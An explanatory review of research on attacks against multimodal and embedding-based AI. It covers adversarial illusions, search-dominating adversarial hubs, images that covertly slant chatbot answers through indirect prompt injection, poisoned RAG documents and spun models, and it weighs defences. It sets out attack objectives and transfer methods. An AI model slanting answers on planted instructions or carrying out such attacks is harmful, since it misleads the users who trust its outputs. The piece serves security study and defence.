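# Tingwei Zhang's research on security risks in multimodal and embedding-based AI

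## Who is Tingwei Zhang, and what does the research claim?

Tingwei Zhang is a computer scientist who studies how attackers can mislead AI systems by tampering with the images, sounds and documents they process. Zhang is a PhD student at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City, advised by Professor Vitaly Shmatikov. Most of the work concerns multi-modal models, which handle several kinds of input (text, pictures, audio) together. The central claim is that attackers can exploit the same mechanism that lets software match a picture to a sentence. A slight change that leaves a picture looking much the same to people can cause a system to classify it as something else or return it for unrelated searches, and can slant what a chatbot says about it.

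Zhang presented these three attacks as one programme in a talk at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in autumn 2025. The notice for the talk, UMass Amherst's *UMass AI&Sec Fall '25 Seminar* (2025), describes Zhang as a third-year student and names the attacks as adversarial illusions, adversarial hubs and indirect prompt injection. A fourth paper, on poisoned text documents, was not part of the talk but addresses similar concerns. All four papers have several authors, so their arguments are not Zhang's alone.

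### Who wrote what

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) began the work on illusions without Zhang in August 2023, with *Ceci n'est pas une pomme*, which showed a handful of examples on a single model. (Eugene Bagdasaryan, then at Cornell Tech, has since moved to UMass Amherst and now spells the name Bagdasarian.) The title comes from the painter René Magritte, whose pictures contradict their own captions; according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian Wins Distinguished Paper Award at 2024 USENIX Security Symposium*, the connection was Shmatikov's idea. The two authors called their evidence preliminary, and they had not measured how well the altered images fooled people or how closely the resulting outputs matched the attacker's target.

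Zhang and Rishi Jha of Cornell joined for the full study, *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2024). It added success rates, a second open model, an attack on a commercial Amazon product and a study of defences. It won a Distinguished Paper Award at USENIX Security, a leading academic computer security conference, and RSAC (2025), a security industry conference, later hosted a session on it.

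Zhang is first author of two more papers. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how to hide instructions in pictures; the second Zhang is Collin Zhang, also of Cornell Tech. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on search systems. Collin Zhang is first author and Tingwei Zhang second on the document-poisoning paper, *Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2024). It was first released in October 2024 and is the most recent of the four to be formally published, in a 2026 version for the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference (Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

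### Wolves, sheep and embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent an input, so that inputs with similar meanings get similar numbers. Models that compute embeddings are called encoders, and they learn from matched pairs, such as a photograph and its caption. In contrastive training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the encoders so that the embeddings of matched pairs move closer together and those of mismatched pairs move apart. After training on enough pairs, the encoders place the embeddings of a wolf photograph and the word "wolf" near each other in one shared space.

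The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which treats each list of numbers as an arrow. To calculate it, software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the product of the arrows' lengths. The answer is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, an encoder that used only two numbers might give the word "wolf" the embedding (1, 0), the word "sheep" (0, 1) and a photograph of a wolf (12, 5). The photograph's similarity would be 12/13, about 0.92, to "wolf" and 5/13, about 0.38, to "sheep", so software that labels a picture with the nearest word would pick "wolf".

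An attacker who would prefer "sheep" looks for a perturbation δ, a small change to the pixels, that swings the photograph's arrow round. Writing x for the photograph and E for the encoders, the attacker minimises

1 − cos( E_image(x + δ), E_text("sheep") ), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

The bound ε keeps the picture close to the original. In the papers, it is often 16/255, so no colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, changes by more than 16. A program searches for the right changes by gradient descent. It calculates how a tiny change in each pixel value would affect the similarity, adjusts all the values in the direction that raises it, trims any that exceed the bound, and repeats. If the embedding ends up at (5, 12), the two similarities have swapped, and the software picks "sheep" for a picture that a person would still call a wolf.

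Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and matched pairs are much further apart than in this toy example. In ImageBind, an open encoder that covers six kinds of input, Zhang and colleagues found an average similarity of only about 0.29 between images and their correct labels. This gives an attacker plenty of room to alter an image so that it is closer to a false label than unaltered images are to their correct ones.

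This starts to affect other people when the encoder is used for search. An image search engine built on such an encoder compares the query's embedding with that of every stored item and returns the k most similar, so someone who types "sheep" now gets the wolf. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system then passes the retrieved items and the question to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker who plants a document in a RAG system must get it to rank high for the query and then to sway the answer, even though the model also receives legitimate documents.

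Gradient descent in this form requires access to the target encoder's parameters, which security researchers call white-box access. Without it, an attacker can try a transfer attack, which means altering the image using a similar public encoder and hoping the result also works on the target. The attacker can also query the target with many slightly different versions of the image and keep the changes that raise the similarity. In the slides for the 2024 conference talk, Zhang and colleagues also list a hybrid that starts with transfer and finishes with queries.

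Many of the main results assume white-box access. In the hubs paper, Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that many services run public encoders and that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret (Kerckhoffs' principle). Their defense is fair for services that run public encoders, but for closed encoders only the transfer and query experiments count as evidence, and their results are much more uneven.

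### Slanted models and planted instructions

Shmatikov's group had been working on slanted output for some years before the papers on images. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) described an attack on the training of models that summarise, translate or generate text. A summariser with "spin" works normally until an article mentions a trigger, such as a certain politician's name. It then produces a flattering summary that still fits the article and scores about as well as before on the standard accuracy measures. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov called the business that could grow from this "propaganda-as-a-service". The attack is possible because a news article has many acceptable summaries, so a model can produce flattering ones without being wrong, which a classifier with only one correct label can't do.

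To build a spun model, the attacker trains it on its ordinary task and a second goal at once. For the second goal, the attacker connects another model, such as one that scores sentiment, to the summariser's output and rewards positive scores when the trigger appears. But the summariser outputs probabilities over words, while the sentiment model takes words as input, and choosing a word breaks the chain of derivatives that training needs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov solved this by feeding the sentiment model "pseudo-words", which are blends of the whole vocabulary weighted by the summariser's probabilities. Performance on the attacker's goal rose by 20 to 30%, and accuracy on the main task stayed largely intact. They also built a defence that checks a model for spin if the defender can supply a list of likely triggers.

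To spin a model, an attacker must tamper with its training, either by poisoning data or by passing a doctored model to someone who will build on it. Indirect prompt injection does not require this. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. Someone plants instructions in third-party content such as a web page, and a language model follows them when an innocent user has it process that content. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they built themselves. Such applications feed models whatever they retrieve and let them call other software, so an attacker can reach a user remotely.

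A few months later, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) extended the idea from text to images and audio in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, with proof-of-concept attacks on two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. They pointed out that isolating a model from the outside world does not protect it, because a user can unknowingly give it the attacker's image. A survey, *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), describes their two attacks. In a targeted-output attack, the image or sound makes the model output a string the attacker chose in advance. In dialog poisoning, it influences how the model behaves throughout the conversation.

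In dialog poisoning, as Zhang and colleagues explain in their paper on self-interpreting images, the model first prints the attacker's instruction in its reply, where anyone can read it, and then follows it because the reply has become part of the conversation. Their own method instead uses a "meta-instruction", an image perturbation that sets the slant, style or added content of the answers without ever appearing as text. They compare it to model spinning, except that the slant comes from the image during use rather than from training, so the model itself is unchanged.

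The answers also have to make sense, and in this respect indirect injection differs from jailbreaking, the subject of most earlier research on adversarial images for chatbots. A jailbreaker is the user, who wants the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, so a stream of abuse in response to a holiday photograph counts as success. In indirect injection the user is the victim, and the same response would reveal the attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore set two conditions for success: the answer must serve the attacker's purpose, and it must be an appropriate response to the user's question about the picture. The document-poisoning paper covers both kinds of attack, but includes jailbreaking only to show how widely its method applies.

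### Three arguments, unevenly tested

The papers' best-supported claim is that shared embeddings and image inputs create new ways to attack AI systems. Applications built on the same encoder all rely on its embeddings, so an attacker who alters an embedding can mislead an application without knowing what it does. Bagdasarian told UMass Amherst that dependence on outside encoders "has opened even private pipelines to adversarial attacks". The tests covered classification, search, and text and image generation, and the attacks worked on all of them to differing degrees.

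The papers on images also argue that images suit attackers better than text does. An attacker can change a pixel very slightly but can only replace a word with another word, and tampered text tends to turn into gibberish that a filter catches. The group's later work weakens this comparison by showing that text is less safe than those papers assume. Zhang and colleagues used adversarial decoding to produce readable poisoned documents, and a filter strict enough to stop most of them also discarded many legitimate ones.

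Zhang and colleagues also argue that the victim is an ordinary user who trusts what the system returns. Their experiments partly support this argument. Automated judges, mostly other language models, rated answers about altered images as still relevant to the picture and the question, but the experiments did not test whether people would believe those answers. Zhang and colleagues cite research by others in which opinionated machine-written text shifted users' views, and they leave studies of their own attack on human users to future work.

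Zhang and colleagues argue that the danger grows as AI systems retrieve material from strangers and act on it, but they mostly assert this and seldom test it. The document-poisoning experiments cover a whole RAG system, from retrieval to answer, but only for text. The researchers tried their hubs on an image search application from Pinecone, a database company, but left for later the case where a language model answers from the retrieved images. They tested the self-interpreting images only on standalone chatbots, and that paper leaves agents, meaning models whose outputs run code or operate other software, to future research. The argument is plausible, and Greshake and colleagues had made much the same case in 2023, but for multi-modal systems these papers show what could create the danger more than they demonstrate it.

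### Security and a model's own goals

In these papers, "alignment" means closeness between two embeddings. Zhang and colleagues note on one of their slides that it is "not to be confused with" safety alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. Zhang's field is adversarial robustness, a branch of computer security that studies how systems behave when somebody tampers with their input. Much of AI safety research is instead about whether training has given a model goals that its developers did not want, which would be a problem even if nobody tampered with the input. An encoder that matches a wolf with "sheep" is a security problem because it is easy to fool, but it has no goals worth worrying about.

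The two questions are connected in models that follow instructions. An assistant that faithfully does what it thinks its user wants will obey a stranger if it mistakes the stranger's instruction for the user's, so good intentions don't protect it. A more specific link comes from LLaVA, which mostly ignored written requests to answer in Spanish or French. Zhang and colleagues got it to answer in those languages noticeably more often by using an altered image. They conjecture that the model's later training had suppressed an ability of the underlying language model without removing it. If they are right, testing a model only with typed requests cannot rule out behaviour that an image might bring back.

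Researchers have known for more than a decade that tiny perturbations make image classifiers fail. Zhang ended a 2024 slide deck by asking what came of "10 years of research and 10 million papers" on robustness. Zhang and colleagues say the research has had little effect on language models. Few developers have adopted the defences, possibly because training a model to resist perturbations tends to make it worse at its ordinary tasks.

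## How can an altered image or sound be read as something else?

An adversarial illusion is an image or sound that people still recognise for what it is, but whose embedding matches something else that an attacker has chosen. As in the wolf-and-sheep example, Zhang and colleagues create one by altering the input, within the bound ε, to maximise the cosine similarity between its embedding and the target's. The target is usually a text, and no picture of it has to exist. In one example, they altered an image of Magritte's painting "This is Not an Apple" until its embedding matched that of Magritte's remark "Everything we see hides another thing."

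For the main test, they took 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and assigned each a random label as its target. They had full access to the two open encoders they attacked, ImageBind (2023) and AudioCLIP (2022), and ran 7,500 rounds of gradient descent per image. The table shows the results for ImageBind, including each average similarity and the equivalent angle between embeddings.

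| Photographs compared with | Average similarity | Angle | Share given that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, no change | 0.29 | 73° | 67% |
| Attacker's label, no change | 0.09 | 85° | 0% |
| Attacker's label, ε = 1/255 | 0.57 | 55° | 93% |
| Attacker's label, ε = 4/255 | 0.87 | 30° | 100% |
| Attacker's label, ε = 16/255 | 0.96 | 17° | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues call the similarity between inputs that belong together "organic" alignment, and the similarity that an attacker creates "adversarial" alignment. Changing each colour value by at most one step out of 255 made adversarial alignment twice as strong as organic alignment. The software then gave altered photographs the attacker's label more often than it gave unaltered photographs the correct one. On AudioCLIP, organic alignment was 0.14, while adversarial alignment reached 0.78 with changes limited to 16/255, and every attack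 succeeded.

Organic alignment is weak because contrastive training only requires the right caption to be nearer than the wrong ones. Encoders also tend to place images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space, a separation called the modality gap. An attacker can move an image's embedding out of the image region and very close to a text's embedding, where the embeddings of ordinary photographs are never found. This makes the attack strong, but it also makes the embedding look odd to anyone who checks.

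### Why one attack reaches many tasks

An attacker doesn't need to know what an application does, because an encoder first turns the input into an embedding and a second model then turns the embedding into a label, a picture or a piece of text. The second model never receives the input itself, so it can't detect that the embedding is wrong. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accessibility app that describes pictures aloud. The attacker can write a false description and alter an image so that its embedding closely matches the text's, even though the app accepts only images.

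To test this on image generation, the researchers passed the embeddings of altered photographs to BindDiffusion, which generates pictures from ImageBind embeddings, and used a separate classifier to label the results. At 16/255, 64% of the generated pictures matched the attacker's target. Only 42% of the pictures generated from unaltered photographs matched the correct label, so the generator's weakness probably explains many of the failed attacks. When applied directly to the altered photographs, the same classifier still gave the original label 77% of the time and never gave the target label. The illusion worked on ImageBind in particular, so a second, independent model might have exposed it.

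How close the altered input's embedding has to be to the target's depends on the task. In a version of the attack that only queried ImageBind, a similarity of 0.26 was enough to fool classification 98% of the time, but none of the generated pictures matched the target. When Zhang and colleagues ran the search longer, until the similarity reached 0.37, 38% of the pictures matched. Classification only requires the target to be the nearest label on the list, whereas a generator uses the whole embedding. Zhang and colleagues call the attack "task-agnostic", but that description is fair only for strong illusions.

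The attack also works between kinds of input that were never paired in an encoder's training. ImageBind's developers trained it without any pairs of sound and text, so its ability to match the two is a by-product. That ability is weak, and the model labelled only 23% of unaltered sounds correctly. Illusions with a bound of 0.05 got the attacker's label every time, but those with a bound of 0.005 got it only 13% of the time. These bounds apply to a spectrogram, a chart of a sound's frequencies over time, so they are not comparable with those for AudioCLIP, which processes the sound wave itself. In one demonstration, the researchers gradually moved a recording of a barking dog towards the text "a classical concert", until the models that generated pictures and descriptions from it treated it as a concert.

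For thermal images there were only two labels, "person" and "street", and at 8/255 every altered image received the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues also altered thermal images to align them with the text "A criminal with a gun", then asked PandaGPT, a chatbot that reads ImageBind embeddings, what was in them. GPT-4o judged whether the descriptions contained anything unsafe, and found nothing unsafe in those of the unaltered images. For the altered images, the share of unsafe descriptions is 64% in the paper's text but 68% in its table and in the conference slides. This share does not measure how often PandaGPT mentioned a criminal or a gun, because GPT-4o judged only whether a description contained unsafe content of any kind.

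### Attacking an encoder from outside

Results vary more without access to the target encoder. Zhang and colleagues made illusions on one open model and tried them on others, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The illusions transferred every time between ImageBind and a version of the image-and-text encoder CLIP, which both use a vision transformer. They transferred about 90% of the time between AudioCLIP and another version of CLIP, which both use ResNet-50, an older design. Illusions made on a model of one design transferred to models of the other only 0 or 1% of the time.

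Zhang and colleagues attribute this transfer to shared architecture, but the models in each successful pair also have a common origin. ImageBind extends a transformer version of CLIP, and AudioCLIP extends a ResNet-50 version. The AudioCLIP result comes from a partly trained copy that is probably still close to CLIP. Illusions did not transfer to the finished AudioCLIP, whose further training had changed its embedding space. A shared architecture is therefore not enough, and the embedding spaces probably also have to be similar.

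To overcome the differences between designs, they optimised one image against both versions of CLIP at once. Images made this way fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and the partly trained AudioCLIP 90% of the time. In their slides, they report an average of 97.5% over four models, but two of these are the versions of CLIP they used to build the illusions. The other two are derived from those versions, so the experiment does not show transfer to an unrelated encoder.

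Amazon's Titan is a harder test because it is a commercial encoder whose design is secret. Of the illusions that Zhang and colleagues made on open models, 3% fooled Titan directly. Their hybrid attack started with these images and altered them further by querying Titan until classification failed. It succeeded on 21 of 50 images (42%), compared with 15 (30%) for queries alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The average was about 18,000 queries per image, which cost roughly a dollar at Amazon's price at the time. That average can hardly include the failures, since more than half of the attempts failed and the limit was 100,000 queries.

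The similarity on Titan reached only 0.42, below the 0.47 for organic alignment. The evidence for Zhang and colleagues' claim that adversarial alignment can exceed any organic alignment therefore comes from the open encoders, although stopping the search early also lowered the Titan figure.

A separate group, Zhifang Zhang, Jiahan Zhang and colleagues (2025), repeated the attack in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* and got quite different transfer rates. At a bound of 8/255, between 25% and 35% of illusions transferred for every pair of models, related or not. The smaller bound may explain why the rates were lower within model families, but not why they were higher between them, so it is still unsettled how much transfer depends on the models being related.

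They also pointed out that an attacker seldom knows the exact words a victim will use. An image that they aligned with "A photo of an elephant" came first in a search for that phrase but dropped sharply for "A walking elephant". Over three encoders, illusions still got the attacker's label 93% of the time when the wording of the label varied. In searches with reworded queries, they came first only 46% of the time on average, and between 10% and 29% of the time on a collection of everyday photographs with captions. (Matching many queries at once takes a different objective, the one behind adversarial hubs.)

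All three encoders date from 2023 or 2024, and few tests cover newer embedding models. More recent work looks at complete assistants instead. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that attacks built on open components often transfer to full assistants, although the studies it cites for this are from 2023. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which studies attacks on frontier models, compares the internal layers of different models and finds that the similarities that help attacks transfer extend beyond the final layer. Illusions use only the final embedding, so their transfer rates may understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

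### Defences and adaptive attacks

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people barely notice, which makes up much of a perturbation. When Zhang and colleagues compressed the altered photographs before encoding them, the attack's success rate in classification fell from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. They then tried an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, and success on compressed images rose to 88% and 94%. But the similarity on ImageBind recovered only to 0.40, compared with 0.77 for uncompressed illusions. At about that level, the query attack misled the image generator 38% of the time, so compression may protect generation better than it protects classification.

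Another defence compares an image's embedding with those of slightly altered copies, such as blurred, flipped or rotated ones. An ordinary photograph's embedding usually changes little, with an average similarity of 0.88 to its copies on ImageBind, while an illusion's changes much more, with an average of 0.37. The illusions that Zhang and colleagues had built to survive JPEG compression scored 0.78, and they concluded that the adaptive attack defeats this check too. Their data support a weaker conclusion, because on AudioCLIP the adapted illusions averaged 0.68 and ordinary photographs 0.89, so a threshold between the two would probably still catch many of the illusions. However, the attack was designed only for JPEG, and one designed against all the alterations would presumably do better.

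Defenders can also detect illusions by their unusual embeddings. Zhifang Zhang and colleagues tested four standard anomaly detectors, which flag embeddings far from those of ordinary images. On one encoder, all four ranked the illusions among roughly the most suspicious 1%. Filtering out anomalies cut the attack's average success rate in classification from 93% to 20%. But when they designed an attack to keep embeddings close to those of ordinary images as well as to the target, 84% of attempts escaped the filter and succeeded.

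Developers could instead train the encoder on perturbed images. Zhang and colleagues expected this to reduce accuracy significantly but did not test it. *RLBind* (Lu, 2025) partly tests it on LanguageBind, a 2024 encoder whose accuracy on images fell from 74% to 3% under attack at 4/255. After adversarial training, accuracy was 77% on clean images and 33% under attack. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because Lu also trained the encoder on labelled examples from the same collection. Training on clean labelled examples alone gave 80%, so adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by about three percentage points. That is much less than Zhang and colleagues expected, but the test does not show whether the encoder became worse at tasks outside its new training data.

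Adversarial training protects mainly against small changes. Zhifang Zhang and colleagues attacked a version of CLIP that had been trained this way. Their illusions produced the attacker's chosen ImageNet label 11% of the time with changes limited to 8/255, 45% at 16/255 and 69% at 32/255.

### Is there a right size for the bound?

Some defences for classifiers come with a mathematical guarantee, known as certified robustness, that no input change within a certain bound can affect the output by more than a fixed amount. For an encoder, this would mean that any two images within the bound of each other get similar embeddings. Zhang and colleagues argue that no bound would be right, because an attacker could exceed a small bound with changes that people still overlook, while a large bound would require the encoder to give similar embeddings to different pictures.

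The evidence is a pair of altered images, each with a maximum change of about 0.3 on a scale where a colour's full range is 1. The first still looks like the original and should keep the original's embedding, while the second shows something different and should have a different embedding. A bound of 0.3 is therefore barely large enough to include the first image but too large to exclude the second.

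The example does show that no single bound can cover every harmless change without also covering some meaningful ones. But 0.3 is nearly five times the 16/255 (about 0.06) used in most of the attacks, and Zhang and colleagues show no pair of images within 16/255 of each other that an encoder ought to tell apart. Such pairs may exist, with faint lettering for instance, but they are probably rare. A guarantee at 16/255 would therefore stop the illusions in the paper while causing the encoder to confuse few pictures it should tell apart, although it would not stop an attacker who made larger changes that still looked harmless. There is also a more practical obstacle, because existing guarantees apply to classifiers with a fixed task, and Zhang and colleagues knew of no multi-modal encoder that used such a guarantee.

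### Rebuilding the image

Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, leave the encoder unchanged and clean the image before encoding it. The paper appeared in the Findings of CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. The researchers pass each image through a variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it. Because the VAE has learned what ordinary pictures look like, rebuilding the image tends to remove the perturbation. The process is partly random, so they rebuild each image ten times, run the application on every version and take the most common answer.

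They tested this on the altered ImageBind photographs that Tingwei Zhang's group had released. The defence cut the share of BindDiffusion's generated pictures that matched the attacker's target from 62% to zero. JPEG compression did the same in their tests, but it had already failed against an adaptive attack. More impressively, the defence preserved much of the original content. With the VAE and voting, 43% of the generated pictures matched the correct label, compared with 25% for JPEG and 42% for unaltered photographs with no defence.

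Akbarian and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the VAE and optimises the image through it. After 3,000 steps, most images had a similarity to the target below 0.19. The researchers counted only 0.8 or more as success, which is too strict, since their own undefended attacks succeeded with an average similarity of 0.52. But 0.19 is still low, because Zhang and colleagues' illusions averaged 0.17 on ImageBind after JPEG compression and fooled classification 5% of the time.

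The failed attack is encouraging, but it may only mean that the search was poor. Akbarian and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the VAE, which disrupts the gradients the attacker relies on. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in 2018 that defences of this kind can give a false sense of security, because an attacker may find a way around the broken gradients. Akbarian and colleagues report no attack that works by queries alone. Zhifang Zhang and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on LanguageBind when it was protected by DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model. The original illusions succeeded only about 10% of the time, but their improved attack got the attacker's label 68% of the time and came first in searches 72% of the time. No one has reported trying that attack on the VAE with voting.

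The defence may also require more computation than it first appears. *Breaking the Illusion* reports in its supplement that the VAE adds 2.3% to the original pipeline's computation, but that figure seems to leave out the vote, which requires the application to process ten versions of every image.

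## How can one planted item dominate search results?

An adversarial hub is an image or sound that an attacker has altered so that a search system returns it for many unrelated queries. A hub has to be close to thousands of queries that the attacker has never seen, while an illusion has to match only one target. The geometry of embeddings still makes hubs surprisingly easy to create, at least when people search for pictures by typing words.

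### Natural hubs

Some items appear in search results far more often than they should, an effect Radovanović and colleagues described in 2010. These items, called hubs, can arise without an attacker. A natural hub's embedding happens to lie unusually close to many others, so the system keeps returning it for unrelated queries.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, explain the effect by comparing distances. Suppose embeddings scatter at random around a centre. The distance between two embeddings depends on the random deviations of both, while the distance from one to the centre depends only on its own, so the squared distance between two embeddings is on average twice the squared distance from either to the centre. In two or three dimensions, many pairs are still close together by chance. But in hundreds of dimensions the deviations average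 out, and almost every pair is about 1.4 times as far apart as each is from the centre. An item placed exactly at the centre would then be the nearest neighbour of nearly everything else.

Li and colleagues proved this for normally distributed embeddings, provided that enough dimensions vary substantially. The number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of items. They also found that almost no items in real collections lie near the centre, so the best position is open to an attacker.

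### Aiming at the average query

Zhang and colleagues aim for the centre of the queries. They take about 100 sample queries, scale each embedding to length 1 and average them to get a centroid, c. They then alter an ordinary image x, within the usual bound ε, to minimise

−cos( E_image(x + δ), c ).

This is the objective for an illusion, with c replacing the single target. The attacker does not need to optimise for each query separately, because an item's average similarity to the sample queries equals its similarity to c multiplied by the length of c.

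In the earlier wolf-and-sheep example, an image whose embedding points halfway between the two words would have a similarity of 0.71 to both. It would rank below the real photograph of a wolf in a search for "wolf", because that photograph scored 0.92. But on MS COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, the average similarity between a caption and its own photograph is only 0.311 in ImageBind. The altered images averaged 0.392 with the captions, and the highest possible average, for an item exactly at the centre, is 0.454. A typical caption is therefore closer to an altered image than to the photograph it describes.

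The centre has to be a true average of the sample captions. Zhang and colleagues found that a hub aimed at this average, the centroid, ranked first for 85% of queries, while one aimed at the most central single caption ranked first for only 12%.

The researchers planted one hub at a time among 5,000 MS COCO photographs and searched with all 25,000 captions. On average, the hub came first for 21,136 captions. The strongest natural hub came first for 102, although each photograph has only five captions of its own. The correct photograph came first for 11% of captions, down from 48% before the attack. However, it still appeared in the top ten for 80%, compared with 81% before, because one hub takes up only one place. The attack therefore badly misleads a person who looks only at the first result, but a language model that receives ten results will usually get the correct photograph along with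 the hub.

The 100 sample captions came from the same collection as the test queries, which affected the results. The hub came first for 36% of MS COCO queries when the samples came from a set of video captions instead, and for 5% when they came from a collection about birds.

### Hubs for one topic

An attacker selling something may want the planted item to appear only in relevant searches. Zhang and colleagues built hubs for captions containing a chosen word. These hubs ranked first for 29% of such captions and in the top ten for 62%. The researchers also grouped the captions into 1,000 clusters by meaning, and hubs built for single clusters ranked first every time.

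The perfect score probably overstates the attack's success, because the researchers seem to have tested these hubs on the same captions they used to build them. In a separate test, they avoided this problem by taking the sample queries from other collections. Cluster hubs then came first for 72% to 97% of the matching MS COCO captions, so the attack generalises.

Cluster hubs appeared in more searches than intended. A cluster contains 25 captions on average, but its hub was the top result for 8.6% of all captions, or more than 2,000. Word hubs almost never appeared in unrelated searches.

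### Where hubs do badly

The attack is much weaker in other settings, as the table shows. The first three rows are for attackers with full access to ImageBind.

| Search | Items in collection | Hub comes first | Hub in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions to photographs | 5,000 | 85.1% | 98.1% |
| Captions to sounds | 816 | 52.2% | 71.2% |
| Photographs to photographs | 200 | 5.5% | 62.2% |
| Photographs to photographs, Pinecone application | 200 | 7.5% | 31.7% |
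| Captions to photographs, transfer to a related encoder | 5,000 | 76.5% | 96.5% |
| Captions to photographs, transfer to other encoders | 5,000 | 0.15% | 0.5% |

Image-to-image search is harder for a hub to dominate because genuine photographs are much closer to a photograph query than to a text query. In text-to-image search, the modality gap keeps genuine photographs far from the query, so a hub can easily outrank them. In ImageBind, two random photographs have an average similarity of 0.292, compared with 0.014 for a random photograph and a random text. On the most resistant encoder, the adversarial hub came first in image-to-image search only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub.

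The Pinecone test used a demonstration application from a company tutorial, with the same 200 bird photographs. Zhang and colleagues did not have the application's exact encoder but knew it was a version of CLIP, so they built the hubs on a public version. The result shows that an outsider can get an irrelevant picture into a working application's results fairly often. It is weak evidence about Pinecone's database, because the database stores whatever embeddings customers compute. The test collection was also tiny.

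In the transfer tests, the researchers attacked each of four encoders with hubs built on the other three. The attack succeeded on ImageBind and the version of CLIP that ImageBind extends. It failed on AudioCLIP and the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, although these two share an architecture. Refining hubs by querying the target 100,000 times worked a little on every encoder, but the refined hubs ranked first for only 1% to 5% of captions, compared with 0.02% for a random image.

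### Query-bank normalisation

Engineers already had remedies for natural hubs, and Zhang and colleagues tested one called query-bank normalisation. The system keeps a bank of typical queries and notes which items come up for them. If one of those items comes first for a new query, the system replaces its similarity s with

exp(βs) / Σ exp(βpⱼ),

where the pⱼ are the item's similarities to the bank queries closest to it and β sets the strength of the correction. An item that is close to everything has a large denominator, so its score drops.

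The defence worked very well against universal hubs. Their share of first places fell from 85.1% to 0%, and the correct photographs recovered to slightly above their original level. But word hubs still came first for 23% of their target captions, and cluster hubs for 95.3%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the queries these hubs target differ from the typical ones in the bank. The defence also made cluster hubs less conspicuous by removing stray appearances that might have given them away. Their share of first places over all captions fell from 8.6% to 0.1%.

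The defence also requires a lot of computation, because the system has to repeat the calculations whenever someone adds an item. If it repeats them only periodically, a new hub can affect results until the next update. A variant that is over 100 times faster let universal hubs into the top ten for 45% of queries, compared with 12% for the full version. The attackers in these tests did not try to evade either version.

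### Finding hubs, or refusing them entry

A defender can also look for hubs directly by running many searches and counting how often each item appears. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner, developed largely at Cisco, that does this. The scanner flags items whose counts are far above the median and gives extra weight to those that appear for queries on many different subjects.

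In collections of about 5,000 images, the scanner found nine of the ten planted hubs among the ten items it ranked most suspicious (an alert budget of 0.2%). The test was fairly easy, because Habler and colleagues optimised the hubs directly as embeddings, without finding images that produced them, and did not try to evade the scanner. They also scanned a million ordinary web passages, and none scored as high as the planted hubs had. But those hubs were in other, much smaller collections, and a budget of 0.1% would still give staff 1,000 passages to check.

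Hubs aimed at one topic were again hard to detect. In a collection that also contained 15 harmless hubs, the scanner raised ten alerts, none of them for the ten topic hubs. It found all ten when Habler and colleagues restricted the queries to the right topic, but a defender would have to know which topic to scan or scan every topic.

A scanner finds a hub only after it has entered the collection. In *When Global Gating Is Enough* (June 2026), Pathak and Sharma propose checking each document on entry. Their system keeps 5,571 "sentinel" queries and records the similarity a new document needs to enter the top ten for each one. It holds back any document that would enter the top ten for too many sentinels. They set the limit at roughly four sentinels so that about 1% of ordinary documents would exceed it.

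Pathak and Sharma tested this on 100,000 text documents, mostly about finance and medicine. At their main setting, the check caught every hub they optimised directly as an embedding. For hubs made of actual words, which are closer to what an attacker could upload, it caught 91% on average over five runs. It also held back 86% of natural hubs, defined here as the 1% of documents that searches return most often, so someone would have to decide whether to trust the sources of many of the collection's most useful documents.

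Checking topic by topic gave Pathak and Sharma no reliable benefit, which seems to contradict Habler and colleagues. Part of the explanation may be that Habler's scanner could raise only ten alerts and harmless hubs used them up, whereas a fixed limit doesn't cap the number of alerts. Another explanation, from Pathak and Sharma, is that queries on different topics point in broadly similar directions in the text encoders they tested, so a hub that is prominent in one topic tends to show up in others. When they suppressed a hub's appearances in other topics enough to hide it, it usually stopped working in its own topic too. The exception was COVID-19 research, a small, isolated subject where a working hub could evade both kinds of check. Neither group tested hubs made by altering real images, so it is unknown how well their methods would catch the cluster hubs that survived query-bank normalisation.

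All counting methods depend on realistic queries. Li and colleagues tested one that used stored documents as sample queries. It cut planted items' share of top-ten results from 77% to 7% when the attacker had used the same documents, but only from 93% to 92% when the attacker had used public lists of questions. Questions and documents occupy somewhat different regions of the embedding space, and the sample queries missed the region where the planted items were. Habler and colleagues also used stored items and cluster centres as queries in their main tests, so their scanner may have the same weakness unless its operator supplies real user queries.

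### From retrieval to the answer

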